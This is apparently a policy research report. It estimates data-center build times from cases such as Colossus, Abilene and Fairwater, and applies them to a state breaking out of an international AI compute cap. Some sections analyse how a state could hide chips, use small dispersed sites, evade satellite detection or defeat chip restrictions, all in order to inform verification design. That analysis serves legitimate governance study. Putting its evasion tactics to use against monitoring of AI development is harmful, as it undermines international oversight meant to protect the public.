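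A list of successive largest sites also exaggerates the speed of construction, because the lead passed from one campus to another, and some had been under construction for years. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its IT power every ten months. When Fairwater Atlanta took the lead in October 2025, it had been under construction for 30 months.

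Projects that stall or never start are missing from the record. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. SynMax reports that developers once said nearly 600 American projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, would come online in 2026. By April, it expected only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts, to come online that year. Some of the rest are just late, but others may be what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", for which developers request electricity without firm plans to build. Work can also stop after it has begun, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

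SynMax comes closest to measuring how long a typical American build takes, but it publishes only the change in the median, not the median itself. After excluding the tents and the most delayed projects, it found that the median build time in 2025 was five months shorter than in its older data. SynMax sells forecasts based on these data. It also reports that Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's, even though one of them was the fastest of all, so a company's fastest build is a poor guide to its usual pace.

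The published dates are enough to estimate a rough median build time for the largest sites. The table below combines the seven campuses above with Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and Abilene. In the table, "first operation" means the date the first large block of chips started running. For Colossus 1, this is the date Musk gave for the first 100,000 chips.

| Measure | Sites | Fastest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
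| First operation, sites already running | 7 | 4 months | 16 months |
| First operation, including forecasts | 10 | 4 months | 27 months |
| First operation, greenfield sites already running | 5 | 16 months | 30 months |
| First operation, greenfield sites including forecasts | 8 | 16 months | 32 months |
| One gigawatt, including forecasts | 8 | 13–15.5 months | About 36 months |

Including the three unfinished campuses raises the median from 16 months in the first row to 27 in the second. A campus begun in 2025 is in the first row only if it was built quickly, because a slower one has no finish date yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as "going from empty land to operational in under two years". Of the five greenfield campuses with chips running, only Abilene and New Carlisle did so.

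These medians describe large companies building for commercial reasons, and some of the sites took longer, or are forecast to take longer, than necessary. Prometheus began as a different project, and the forecasts for Hyperion and New Mexico assume that no building opens before its power supply or the whole campus is ready. But if Hyperion and New Mexico each opened their first building a year earlier than forecast, the median for all ten sites would fall only from 27 months to 26.

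## Which steps ran in parallel and which set the pace

Builders of large clusters work on many steps at once, so a build takes much less time than the sum of its steps. The lower limit is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose separate crews handle the building, the power supply and the equipment, and nobody can test the cluster until all three are ready. Then:

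build time = the longest of the separate chains + the final steps that need all of them

Speeding up any chain of steps other than the slowest doesn't finish the cluster sooner. At Prometheus, for example, Meta put up tents quickly but still had to wait for a gas plant. A step's cost is a poor guide to whether it sets the pace. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, yet a delay to one item can halt the whole project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*.

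### Site, permits and power

A builder first needs land or a building. JLL's *Rise of the Data Centers* (2025), a slide deck from a real estate firm, allows 30 days for a letter of intent, 60–90 days for a purchase contract and 45 days to close the deal, or about five months in all. Renting can be much quicker; xAI took only a few weeks in Memphis.

Design comes next, because it depends on the site and the available power. JLL allows 12–18 months for design and a power study combined. Design alone can go much faster. At Abilene, Crusoe's team first met less than three months before land clearing began. ENR reports that the electricians saved effort by leaving out the spare circuits owners usually request.

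Permits need at least an outline design. JLL allows 6–12 months for zoning. A site with gas generators also needs an air permit. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that this can take a year or more, even in a fast state like Texas.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) explains that the length of the air review depends on a plant's size and location. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant per year usually needs a full federal review, which can add years. At the paper's illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 140 MW plant running all year would emit about 135 tons and avoid that review. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails the federal ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons. Fuel cells, which make electricity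 from gas without burning it, can get through review much faster. Texas authorized one proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application.

The utility can't study a new connection until it knows the site. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts the average wait for grid power in the United States at four years, up from 12–18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the average for 100 MW is seven years. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*, citing the real estate firm CBRE, gives a wait of two to four years in the main markets. Builders can avoid some of this wait by choosing a site with a working substation, as Crusoe did.

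On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the equipment can take more than a year to get. Crews can install a small gas turbine in two to four weeks, but at the end of 2025 Pandey and colleagues put the wait for a new one at 12–36 months. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues found that the first free production slots were after 2030. Reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, took 15–24 months to get.

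Gas supply can also cause delays. At Oracle's Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, a pipeline was due in August 2026 but still had no approved route when that date passed. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

### Equipment, chips and commissioning

A builder can order long-lead equipment once the design fixes the equipment's size. Connect CRE reports an average wait of 33 weeks, with transformers, generators and chillers the slowest to arrive. A survey cited in Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the average for large transformers at 128 weeks. Because chillers are also slow to arrive, the time needed for cooling depends on equipment orders as well as pipework.

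Switchgear, which routes and cuts off power inside the site, has an average lead time of 44 weeks, according to a survey cited by the vendor Giga Energy. The company also says contractors report waits of two to three years for medium-voltage switchgear built to data center specifications. Giga Energy benefits when customers order early, which gives it a reason to emphasize long waits, but even the survey average is most of a year.

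The shell needs a design and permits first. Lovely says it takes 18–24 months in most American markets, while Crusoe planned 12 months for its first Abilene building and nine for the fit-out. Chips can be on order during all of this work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying them takes about half a year for purchases of up to $1 billion. Racks and cabling can be installed only once the chips have arrived and the hall has working power and cooling. Oracle took about three months to fill its first building.

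Commissioning usually has five levels. Engineers test equipment at the factory, check it after installation, power it up for the first time, test each system on its own, and run all the systems together while simulating failures such as a loss of grid power. *Data Centre Commissioning*, a blog post by the data center operator Daou IDC, gives 4–6 weeks for the last level in an air-cooled hall and 10–14 weeks in a liquid-cooled one. Liquid cooling adds thousands of pipe connections that crews must test for pressure and leaks.

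Archdesk, another company blog, gives 10–14 weeks for all five levels together. The two figures can't both be right for the same hall, so three months for the final tests of a liquid-cooled hall is probably cautious. The earlier levels need not add to the build time. Applied Digital's *Power, Cooling, and Risk*, a data center developer's promotional piece, describes commissioning as starting 30–45 days after groundbreaking.

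The final tests also need load banks, devices that produce heat in place of the racks. Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centers, says liquid-cooled versions are not yet widely available. It adds that companies in a hurry to train a model might trust the manufacturer's factory tests without witnessing them.

### A 100 MW cluster, step by step

The example below is a cluster with about 50,000 chips, 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power, which is about the size of one Abilene building. The durations come from the ranges above or from Abilene, except for the final month and the split of the nine-month fit-out into two parts, which are assumptions.

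| Step | Months | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Site purchase | 5 | Nothing |
| Design | 3 | Site |
| Permits | 6 | Design |
| Grid connection | 48 | Site |
| Long-lead equipment, including a large transformer | 30 | Design |
| Shell | 12 | Permits |
| Interior work: pipes and cable routes | 6 | Shell |
| Installing power and cooling equipment | 3 | Interior work and equipment |
| Commissioning the building | 3 | Installed equipment and live power |
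| Chip delivery | 6 | Nothing |
| Racks and cabling | 3 | Commissioned building and chips |
| Burn-in and ramp to full size | 1 | Racks and cabling |

One after another, these steps take 126 months, or ten and a half years. Nobody builds this way. If each step starts as soon as the steps it depends on are finished, three chains run side by side:

- **Building:** site, design, permits, shell and interior work end in month 32.
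- **Equipment:** site, design, delivery and installation end in month 41.
- **Grid:** site and connection end in month 53.

The grid connection sets the pace. Everything else needed before the last three steps is ready a year earlier, and those steps add seven months, for a total of 60. Using an existing building would save 12 months of construction but would not shorten the total. If the utility needed two years instead of four, the total would fall by only 12 months, because the transformer order would then set the pace.

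A builder could instead rent an empty factory in one month and order gas engines with a 15-month wait. It would not have to build a shell, wait for a grid connection or order a large transformer. Interior work could start once the design was done, because the air permit is needed only to run the engines. That work would end in month 10, but the engines, ordered in month 4, would arrive in month 19. If the rest of the equipment arrived no later than the engines, the wait for engines would be on the critical path, and installation, commissioning, racks and ramp would bring the total to 29 months. If medium-voltage switchgear took two years to arrive, it would be on the critical path instead, and the total would be 38 months.

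If the engines and other equipment are already available, the build takes 20 months and the fit-out sets the pace. Removing the 15-month wait for equipment saves only nine months, because the fit-out would have taken most of the remaining time anyway.

The builder can save more time by dividing the building into four halls and having each crew start on the next hall as soon as it finishes one. If each step takes a quarter as long for one hall as for all four, the first hall is ready for training shortly before month 8. The last is full soon after month 12, and the whole cluster can work on one model after about 13 months. Interior work sets the pace. Chips ordered at the start would arrive in month 6, only a month before the first hall needs them.

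This last schedule also leaves little time to get permits. An air permit granted in month 10 would delay the first hall by nearly four months if the builder waited for it before starting the engines.

| Version | Months to a run on all chips | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in turn | 126 | Every step |
| Overlap, new building, grid power | 60 | Grid connection |
| Existing building, new engines | 29 | Waiting for engines |
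| Existing building, equipment available | 20 | Fit-out |
| The same, hall by hall, no wait for the air permit | 13 | Interior work |

The shorter versions are in line with other estimates. At Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt, this cluster would cost $3.8 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports typical build times of 12–18 months. But xAI built a somewhat larger cluster in about half the time of the fastest version, even counting from Musk's first call with the Memphis chamber, so it must have shortened the steps as well as overlapping them.

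### Four ways of saving time

Overlap removes waiting time while leaving the amount of work about the same. Prefabrication is a form of overlap, because a factory can assemble electrical rooms and pipework while crews prepare the site. It also helps when electricians are scarce, since Holbrook and colleagues estimate that it cuts on-site labor by about 63%. The risk is rework. Daou IDC points out that when one item arrives late, crews often have to return to installation work they had already finished and checked.

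A builder can also reuse a factory, a substation or a gas main. This saves the time needed to build it, but shortens the whole project only if that step was setting the pace. Reuse also depends on what is available. An empty factory with a weak power supply may be worth less than open land beside a working substation.

A third way is to use temporary equipment, which lets builders finish part of the work after the cluster is running. Truck-mounted generators can power a site until the grid connection is ready, and suppliers can truck in compressed gas until a pipeline opens. According to SynMax, Meta's tents let it install chips before the permanent buildings were finished.

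A company that only trains models can also manage with fewer spare generators. Pandey and colleagues note that training can tolerate power interruptions because large clusters often break down anyway.

Temporary power still has to be steady. At Colossus 1, the load swung by 10–20 MW several times a second, which wore down the turbine shafts until xAI added batteries. Federal rules exempt portable engines from ordinary permits if they stay less than 12 months, but only the smallest turbines qualify.

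Placing orders before the public start, by contrast, mostly changes the date from which the build is timed. In the 29-month version, the builder orders the engines in month 4, 25 months before the full-size run. If the builder instead orders them five months before starting on the lease, they arrive in month 10, just as the interior work ends, and the build takes 20 months from the start of the lease. The published build time falls by nine months, but the engines take as long to arrive as before, and 25 months still pass between the order and the full-size run.

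Developers commonly order materials up to 24 months ahead, though more than half of projects in 2025 still had construction delays of three months or more, according to Facilities Management Advisor. Some developers keep 6–12 months of equipment in stock. Pandey and colleagues found that the large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023.

A buyer who hasn't ordered early can sometimes pay to take over another buyer's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues cite one turbine slot that sold for 16% above its fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. The new owner gets a turbine sooner because the original buyer has already done the waiting, but the turbine takes just as long to make.

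### From powered chips to one training run

Once the chips have power, engineers still have to find the faulty ones. They do this by burn-in, running the machines under heavy load before training starts. Training works chips so hard that it can expose defects the manufacturer's tests missed, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

Some of these defects cause silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini.

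A single stuck network exchange between chips can leave the others idle without triggering an alarm. *Mycroft* (2025) calls such faults "gray failures" and distinguishes them from slow machines, which hold back the rest without stopping them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs, in the company's training clusters over three months. ByteDance's engineers remove suspect machines quickly without waiting to find the exact fault, because thousands of chips may sit idle during the search.

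Breakdowns become more frequent as the cluster grows. Meta's run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, as *MoFa* (2025) reports. That is one failure per 51,000 hours of chip operation. If other chips fail at the same rate, the average time between failures is:

hours between failures = 51,000 ÷ number of chips

In the example, one hall of 12,500 chips would have a failure about every four hours, all 50,000 chips together about every hour, and a cluster of 100,000 every half hour. The rate will differ for newer chips, and burn-in should lower it by removing the weakest chips.

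A single failed chip can halt the whole job, so engineers save the training state at intervals and restart from the last saved copy after a failure. If the restart and the work lost since the last save add up to 20 minutes per failure, one hall would lose about 8% of its time and the full cluster about a third. A recovery system that is fast enough for the first hall may therefore be far too slow for all four halls.

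Other weaknesses appear only when the whole cluster is in use, so tests on a few racks miss them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a working cluster with 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, found that storage had become a bottleneck because its capacity did not match that of the chips. Saving a model's state puts a heavy load on storage, so this mismatch can also slow recovery.

Engineers can do much of this work while crews are still installing racks, by burning in each hall as it fills and then joining the halls. The example allows a month for the rest, which is close to the roughly 25 days that apparently passed at Colossus 1 between Musk's September announcement and all the chips running at once. That is a single, uncertain case, and a team joining 50,000 chips for the first time could easily need longer.

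## Whether a company's build time carries over to a state breakout

A state breaking a compute cap would go through most of the same steps as a company building a cluster. The simplest estimate of its assembly time therefore borrows the fastest company's build time:

1. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months.
2. A state could match xAI's skill, money and suppliers.
3. The state already holds the chips.
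4. Acting against an agreement would not slow the state down.
5. So its assembly time could be about four months.

Because the conclusion is about what a state could do, a single fast build can support it if the state's position is similar enough to xAI's. But the two positions differ in ways that could make a state either faster or slower. A government has powers that no company has, and it may already have a suitable cluster running. It may also lose the use of its chips, its suppliers and much of its workforce because it is breaking an agreement.

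### What one fast build can show

The main construction work at Colossus 1 took about four months, but assembling the working cluster took longer. More than six months passed between Musk's call with the Memphis chamber and the first time all the chips ran together, even though xAI started with a well-equipped factory.

One record is also weak evidence of how fast builders are in general. The other large American sites with known dates all took at least 16 months from land clearing to opening. Typical builds are the better guide for a government deciding whether to break an agreement, because it wants to know how long its own project would probably take. But one real case matters a lot to the other states, because they have to prepare for the fastest breakout that is realistically possible.

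How long a breakout takes also depends on the level of the cap. If the cap were as low as the draft treaty's, the first part of a cluster would be enough to exceed it.

### Skill, money and suppliers

Money is the easiest of the three for a state to match. At Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt, the facility for 100,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 billion, excluding the servers and network, and many governments could pay that.

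Suppliers are harder to replace. xAI bought or rented nearly everything on the open market, from assembled racks to gas turbines. A customer in good standing can call on the manufacturers' engineers when new equipment fails. A state under sanctions could lose both the deliveries and the engineers. The loss would probably hurt most during commissioning, when crews find out which parts are faulty or missing.

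In many countries, foreign companies also run the data centers. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. They call this an initial estimate. A government could seize such a site, but it would then need its own people to run it.

This objection is much weaker for the United States and China, because American companies operate the largest American sites and China has its own builders and chipmakers. But the fastest documented Chinese build, Envision's, reportedly took just under a year, far longer than four months. A government in a hurry might build much faster. The premise is therefore plausible but untested for China, and probably false for most other countries.

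### What it means to hold the chips

To break out, a state must be free to use the chips it owns or has on its territory as it likes, and the proposed agreements would take that freedom away. The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first.

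Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would similarly move almost all chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that a country could declare.

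These figures weaken the four-month argument. If nearly all of a state's chips are in monitored data centers, those chips already have power, cooling and a network. A state willing to expel the inspectors would take over working clusters and have little left to build, while one that wanted to keep its breakout secret could not use those chips at all. The four-month figure applies only when the state has chips but no working cluster for them. It might have hidden the chips before the agreement, smuggled them in afterwards, kept them in storage or spread them over many small sites.

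There could be enough unaccounted-for chips for a large cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The Plan A estimate of 1.5% implies fewer, about 300,000. Both numbers exceed 100,000, but the missing chips would belong to many owners in many countries, and a single state would have only some of them.

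The gap is largest at the start of an agreement. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post that applies the idea behind the Iran nuclear deal to AI, points out that the Iran deal bound a country that had no bombs yet. A large stock of AI chips, however, already exists, and nobody monitors it well. New chips are easier to track because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it produces about 60 machines a year. Once inspectors control production, a state that breaks out can use only the chips it already has.

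A state with scattered chips could gather them at one site or link them where they are. Gathering them means moving servers and often combining different models of chip in one network. Linking them avoids building a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and judges that a state would accept a training run that cost 30% more this way. Epoch AI is more cautious about whether companies will soon train like this, because connections between sites add points where a run can fail. If the method works well at full scale, a state doesn't need a 100,000-chip site, and the record for building one is a poor guide to how long the state would take to assemble its chips.

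The chips might also come with technical restrictions. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and five would limit the speed of the connections between chips. In one version, groups of 128 chips have fast internal links but very slow links to the outside, so they can run finished models for users but are unsuited to large-scale training. A state that seized such a site would have chips, power and cooling, but it would have to rebuild the network or defeat the restriction before it could train a large model. That could be quick if the limit is in the cabling, but much slower if it is in the chips themselves.

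### Powers that companies lack

A government can waive permits, reassign electricity and take over buildings. Each of these saves time only if the step it removes would have delayed completion.

Waiving permits would save a state a lot of time compared with an ordinary build, where an air permit alone can take a year. It would gain the state little over the fastest builds, because xAI did not wait for its turbine permits either.

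Control over electricity would help a state more. A new customer in the United States waits four years on average for a grid connection. A government could instead close a steelworks and give its power to the cluster, which could also use the building. It could also take transformers and generators from other projects. Crews would still have to install cooling, power distribution and a network, so fit-out and commissioning would determine the build time, as they do in the faster versions of the 100 MW example.

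A state could also do much of the construction before it broke any rule. A cap on training need not forbid empty data center halls or power plants, and both have innocent uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Finished halls can also stand idle for ordinary commercial reasons, as Meta's in Louisiana probably will until their power plant is ready. A state with finished halls could start training soon after it decided to break out. But those halls would have taken as long to build as anyone else's, and other states could have watched the construction.

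Ordinary data center halls have cooling designed for racks that draw far less power than AI racks, so they are an imperfect substitute for AI halls. Some H100 servers use air cooling and could go into an ordinary hall if crews spread them out. The latest liquid-cooled racks would need new pipes and chillers.

The quickest way for a state to break the cap is to use data centers that are already running. Epoch AI lists five American campuses with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents each. A government that took control of one could stop its existing work and start a training run without building anything. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a much larger national project, with computing power equal to about 27 million H100s. In 100 days it could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 300,000 times the draft treaty's limit. That project would depend on new purchases and enough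 electricity, but a state would need only a tiny fraction of its computing to break the cap.

An agreement can make this problem worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticizes the plan for pausing software progress while the stock of computing keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. If the deal broke down, both countries could use all that computing to develop more powerful AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth as useful while the countries cooperate. It accepts that a breakdown would be dangerous and recommends preparing for one through "mutually assured compute destruction".

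Koopmanschap and Barten put some trust in a simpler safeguard. If all the chips are in known facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. That would work well against a company, but it would work against the host country's government only while someone else controls the switch.

### Open and secret breakout

Whether acting against an agreement slows a state down depends mainly on whether it acts openly.

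| | Open breakout | Secret breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Any on its territory, including monitored ones | Only those unknown to inspectors |
| Buildings and power | Any the government can take | Only those that attract no attention |
| Workforce | Thousands, hired openly | Few, and carefully vetted |
| Foreign suppliers | Likely to withdraw | May keep selling while they don't know the purpose |
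| Main threat to the schedule | Sanctions, sabotage or attack | Slow work and discovery |

A state that breaks out openly can build as fast as its crews and supplies allow. Foreign suppliers could stop deliveries, but that matters less if the state has already stockpiled what it needs. The greater risk to the state is that other countries stop the project by force. The draft treaty would let its members disrupt dangerous AI development if other pressure failed. xAI faced lawsuits and local opposition but no comparable threat. Its build time shows how fast an open breakout could go if nobody interfered, but a threatened government might need extra time to protect its site.

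A state could also leave an agreement legally. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. A state that used such a clause might avoid some sanctions and keep some of its suppliers. But it would have to announce its intention to leave, so the other members would know when to start preparing.

Secrecy slows construction because each worker added to speed it up is also a possible informant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. According to the paper, how well whistleblower programs work depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

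Crews at Abilene had worked about 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings by May 2025. A vetted team of 500 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need almost three years to do the same. Fitting out an existing building takes less labor, but a small team would still lengthen the job.

Equipment is also harder to get for a state that is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten include sales records, building permits and company documents among the sources that can expose one. A government can hide its own permits, but it has less control over a foreign manufacturer's records. If it avoids foreign manufacturers, it has fewer sellers and will often wait longer for deliveries.

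Epoch AI considers the secrecy of the Manhattan Project a misleading precedent for AI, because a data center of this size is much harder to hide. But a state would not have to keep the whole project secret. It could prepare quietly and then finish in the open, either when someone discovered the work or when it was far enough along. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or even as a violation in its own right. Keeping them out would therefore soon turn a secret breakout into an open one. Other states would then care much more about how much work remained than about the total build time.

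### Whether others would notice the construction

Epoch AI argues that large sites are hard to hide, partly because satellites can photograph their outdoor cooling equipment. Building a gigawatt-scale data center also involves thousands of workers from several organizations, and vetting them all is difficult.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead recommends tracking chips first. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state that had the chips could probably hide each such site. Most data centers contain no AI chips, so inspecting all of them would waste effort and could intrude on secret government networks. The supply of chips, by contrast, passes through fewer than 20 factories.

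Much of this disagreement arises because each side has a different size of site in mind. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a site above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site that size usually has a bank of cooling towers or large chillers, but its building can be as small as 2,000 square meters. That combination stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hotel or a hospital.

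The 10 MW threshold comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but do not rule it out.

A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about ten times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so Epoch AI is probably right that other states would very likely see a build like the one xAI completed in Memphis. The case for tracking chips is stronger if a state can spread its training over many small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that a state can do this with little loss of efficiency. The paper describes this as a pessimistic assumption, made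 so that its proposals would still work if the assumption proved true.

An observer who finds a site may also not know what it is for. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which was probably too low. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center holds AI chips, though heat images can show that it runs day and night. Harack and colleagues conclude that one state can broadly track another's investment in computing and power from outside, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with commercial sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it.

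Construction can therefore raise suspicion, but confirming a breakout takes other evidence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers, and the Federation of American Scientists likewise describes them as one complementary layer. An article in the security policy publication War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centers, once identified, to hand over logs of their use. The article also notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection. If AI negotiators made a similar compromise, they might limit only the sites that are visible from outside, and a state could then use smaller sites without breaking the agreement.

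Chip tracking could give an earlier warning than satellite images. If chips disappear from a monitored site, inspectors can report it before the state has built a new site to house them. But tracking would not reveal chips that a state hid before the agreement began. The construction and operation of the site housing those chips may be the only physical signs that other states can look for.

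## Estimated assembly times for a breakout and the warning they leave

A breakout consists of preparation, assembly and training. Preparation is whatever a state does before it decides to build the cluster, such as hiding chips, stockpiling generators or putting up halls with an innocent use. Assembly lasts from that decision to the start of the training run. Training lasts until the run passes the agreed limit.

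A state can prepare years ahead, even before an agreement exists, and so shorten the assembly without giving other states a violation to respond to. Assembly and training can also overlap, because engineers can start a run on the first finished hall and restart it on more chips as crews add them. The time this overlap saves depends on the length of the run, which depends on the cap.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

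An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its speed in 8-bit. Large training runs leave part of that speed unused. At 40% utilization, one chip running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing a cap by that number gives the number of chips a state needs to reach the cap in 90 days. The power figures in the table are based on the 139 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for the first 100,000 H100s in Memphis. The last column treats all 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the largest known site, as if they could work on one training run.

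| Cap (operations) | H100s for a 90-day run | IT power | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 290 days | 20 days |

These numbers depend on the assumptions. A 180-day run needs half as many chips. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes in its cost estimates, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 130 chips instead of 320. The power needed depends on the type of chip. A cluster of 320,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 270 MW with the chips used at Colossus 2 and about 670 MW with the Huawei chips used at Horinger.

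The power figures agree fairly well with *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability that puts the grid supply for a cluster of 100,000 chips at 130–180 MW. The low end of that range matches the power of the servers alone and is below the 139 MW that all the computing equipment draws. The high end is slightly below the 195 MW implied by Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and losses.

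Whether a state has to build anything depends on the level of the cap. At 10²⁴ operations, it needs only five racks of the kind Supermicro delivered to Memphis, which would fit in a server room. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Going several times over the limit also takes little equipment. By the draft's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Training either in 90 days would take 1,300 to 1,600 H100s, drawing about 2 MW. Satellites are unlikely to pick out a site that small, and the record of large builds is little help in estimating how long a breakout would take under such a cap.

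For a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, a state needs a facility about a third the size of the first Memphis cluster. The servers, network and building would cost $1–1.6 billion, based on the price *Sovereign by necessity?* gives for 100,000 chips. A 10²⁷ FLOP run needs either more chips than Colossus 1 holds or most of a year on a smaller cluster.

A state may care more about what its model can do than about the number of operations used to train it. The same paper estimates that in 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. If methods kept improving at that rate during an agreement, a state could reach a given level of ability with fewer chips each year. The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason.

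The same arithmetic shows how much time a state could save by training while it is still installing chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days (chips multiplied by days). Suppose crews bring 1,000 chips a day into operation, less than a third of the rate Epoch AI's dates imply for Colossus 1 in late August 2024. If the state finishes the cluster before it starts training, its fastest plan is to install 54,000 chips in 54 days and then train for another 54, for a total of 108 days. If it trains from the start on whatever chips are running, it passes the cap after 76 days. The saving is at most 32 days, because each enlargement interrupts the run and brings new faults.

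### Three starting points

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on the builds in Memphis, Abilene and elsewhere. They assume an open breakout by a state that holds the chips and can take the power it needs. The two construction cases cover clusters of roughly 32,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Starting point | First training | All chips in one run | If one assumption changes | All chips in one run, after the change |
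|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running data center | 1 week to 1 month | 1 week to 2 months | The network is too slow for training | 3–5 months |
| Existing building, filled from stock | 3–8 months | 5–13 months | Generators take 15 months to arrive | 18–25 months |
| Open land | 13–27 months | 15–30 months | The site must wait for a normal grid connection | About 5 years |

**Running data center.** The low estimate of one week is a judgment for a site that already trains large models, where the operator has to stop the existing jobs, load the new code and data, and start. The high estimate of just under two months is based on Colossus 1. Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would take over the whole site, with access within the month. Epoch AI assumes that it began using the chips on June 1, which would mean that a handover between willing companies took 26 days. The estimate adds the roughly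 25 days that xAI apparently needed in 2024 to get all its chips working on one job. A government that seized a site from an unwilling operator could take longer.

The longer estimate in the table assumes that an agreement had slowed the links between chips and that engineers could restore their speed with new cables and switches. This work might take about three months, the time allowed for racks and cabling in the 100 MW example.

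For an **existing building**, the lower end of the estimate comes from xAI, which took 89 days from the first visible work to the day Musk said the system was live, and about 156 days until all 100,000 chips ran together. The upper end comes from the hall-by-hall version of the 100 MW example, in which the first hall is ready shortly before month 8 and the whole cluster after 13 months. Epoch AI by default allows 150 days from a finished roof to operation, which is close to the lower end.

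These times depend heavily on the state having generators, switchgear and cooling equipment in stock as well as chips. If it has to order gas engines with a 15-month wait, even a crew as fast as xAI's needs about 18 months. In the slower schedule, the engines arrive in month 19 and the full cluster is ready around month 25.

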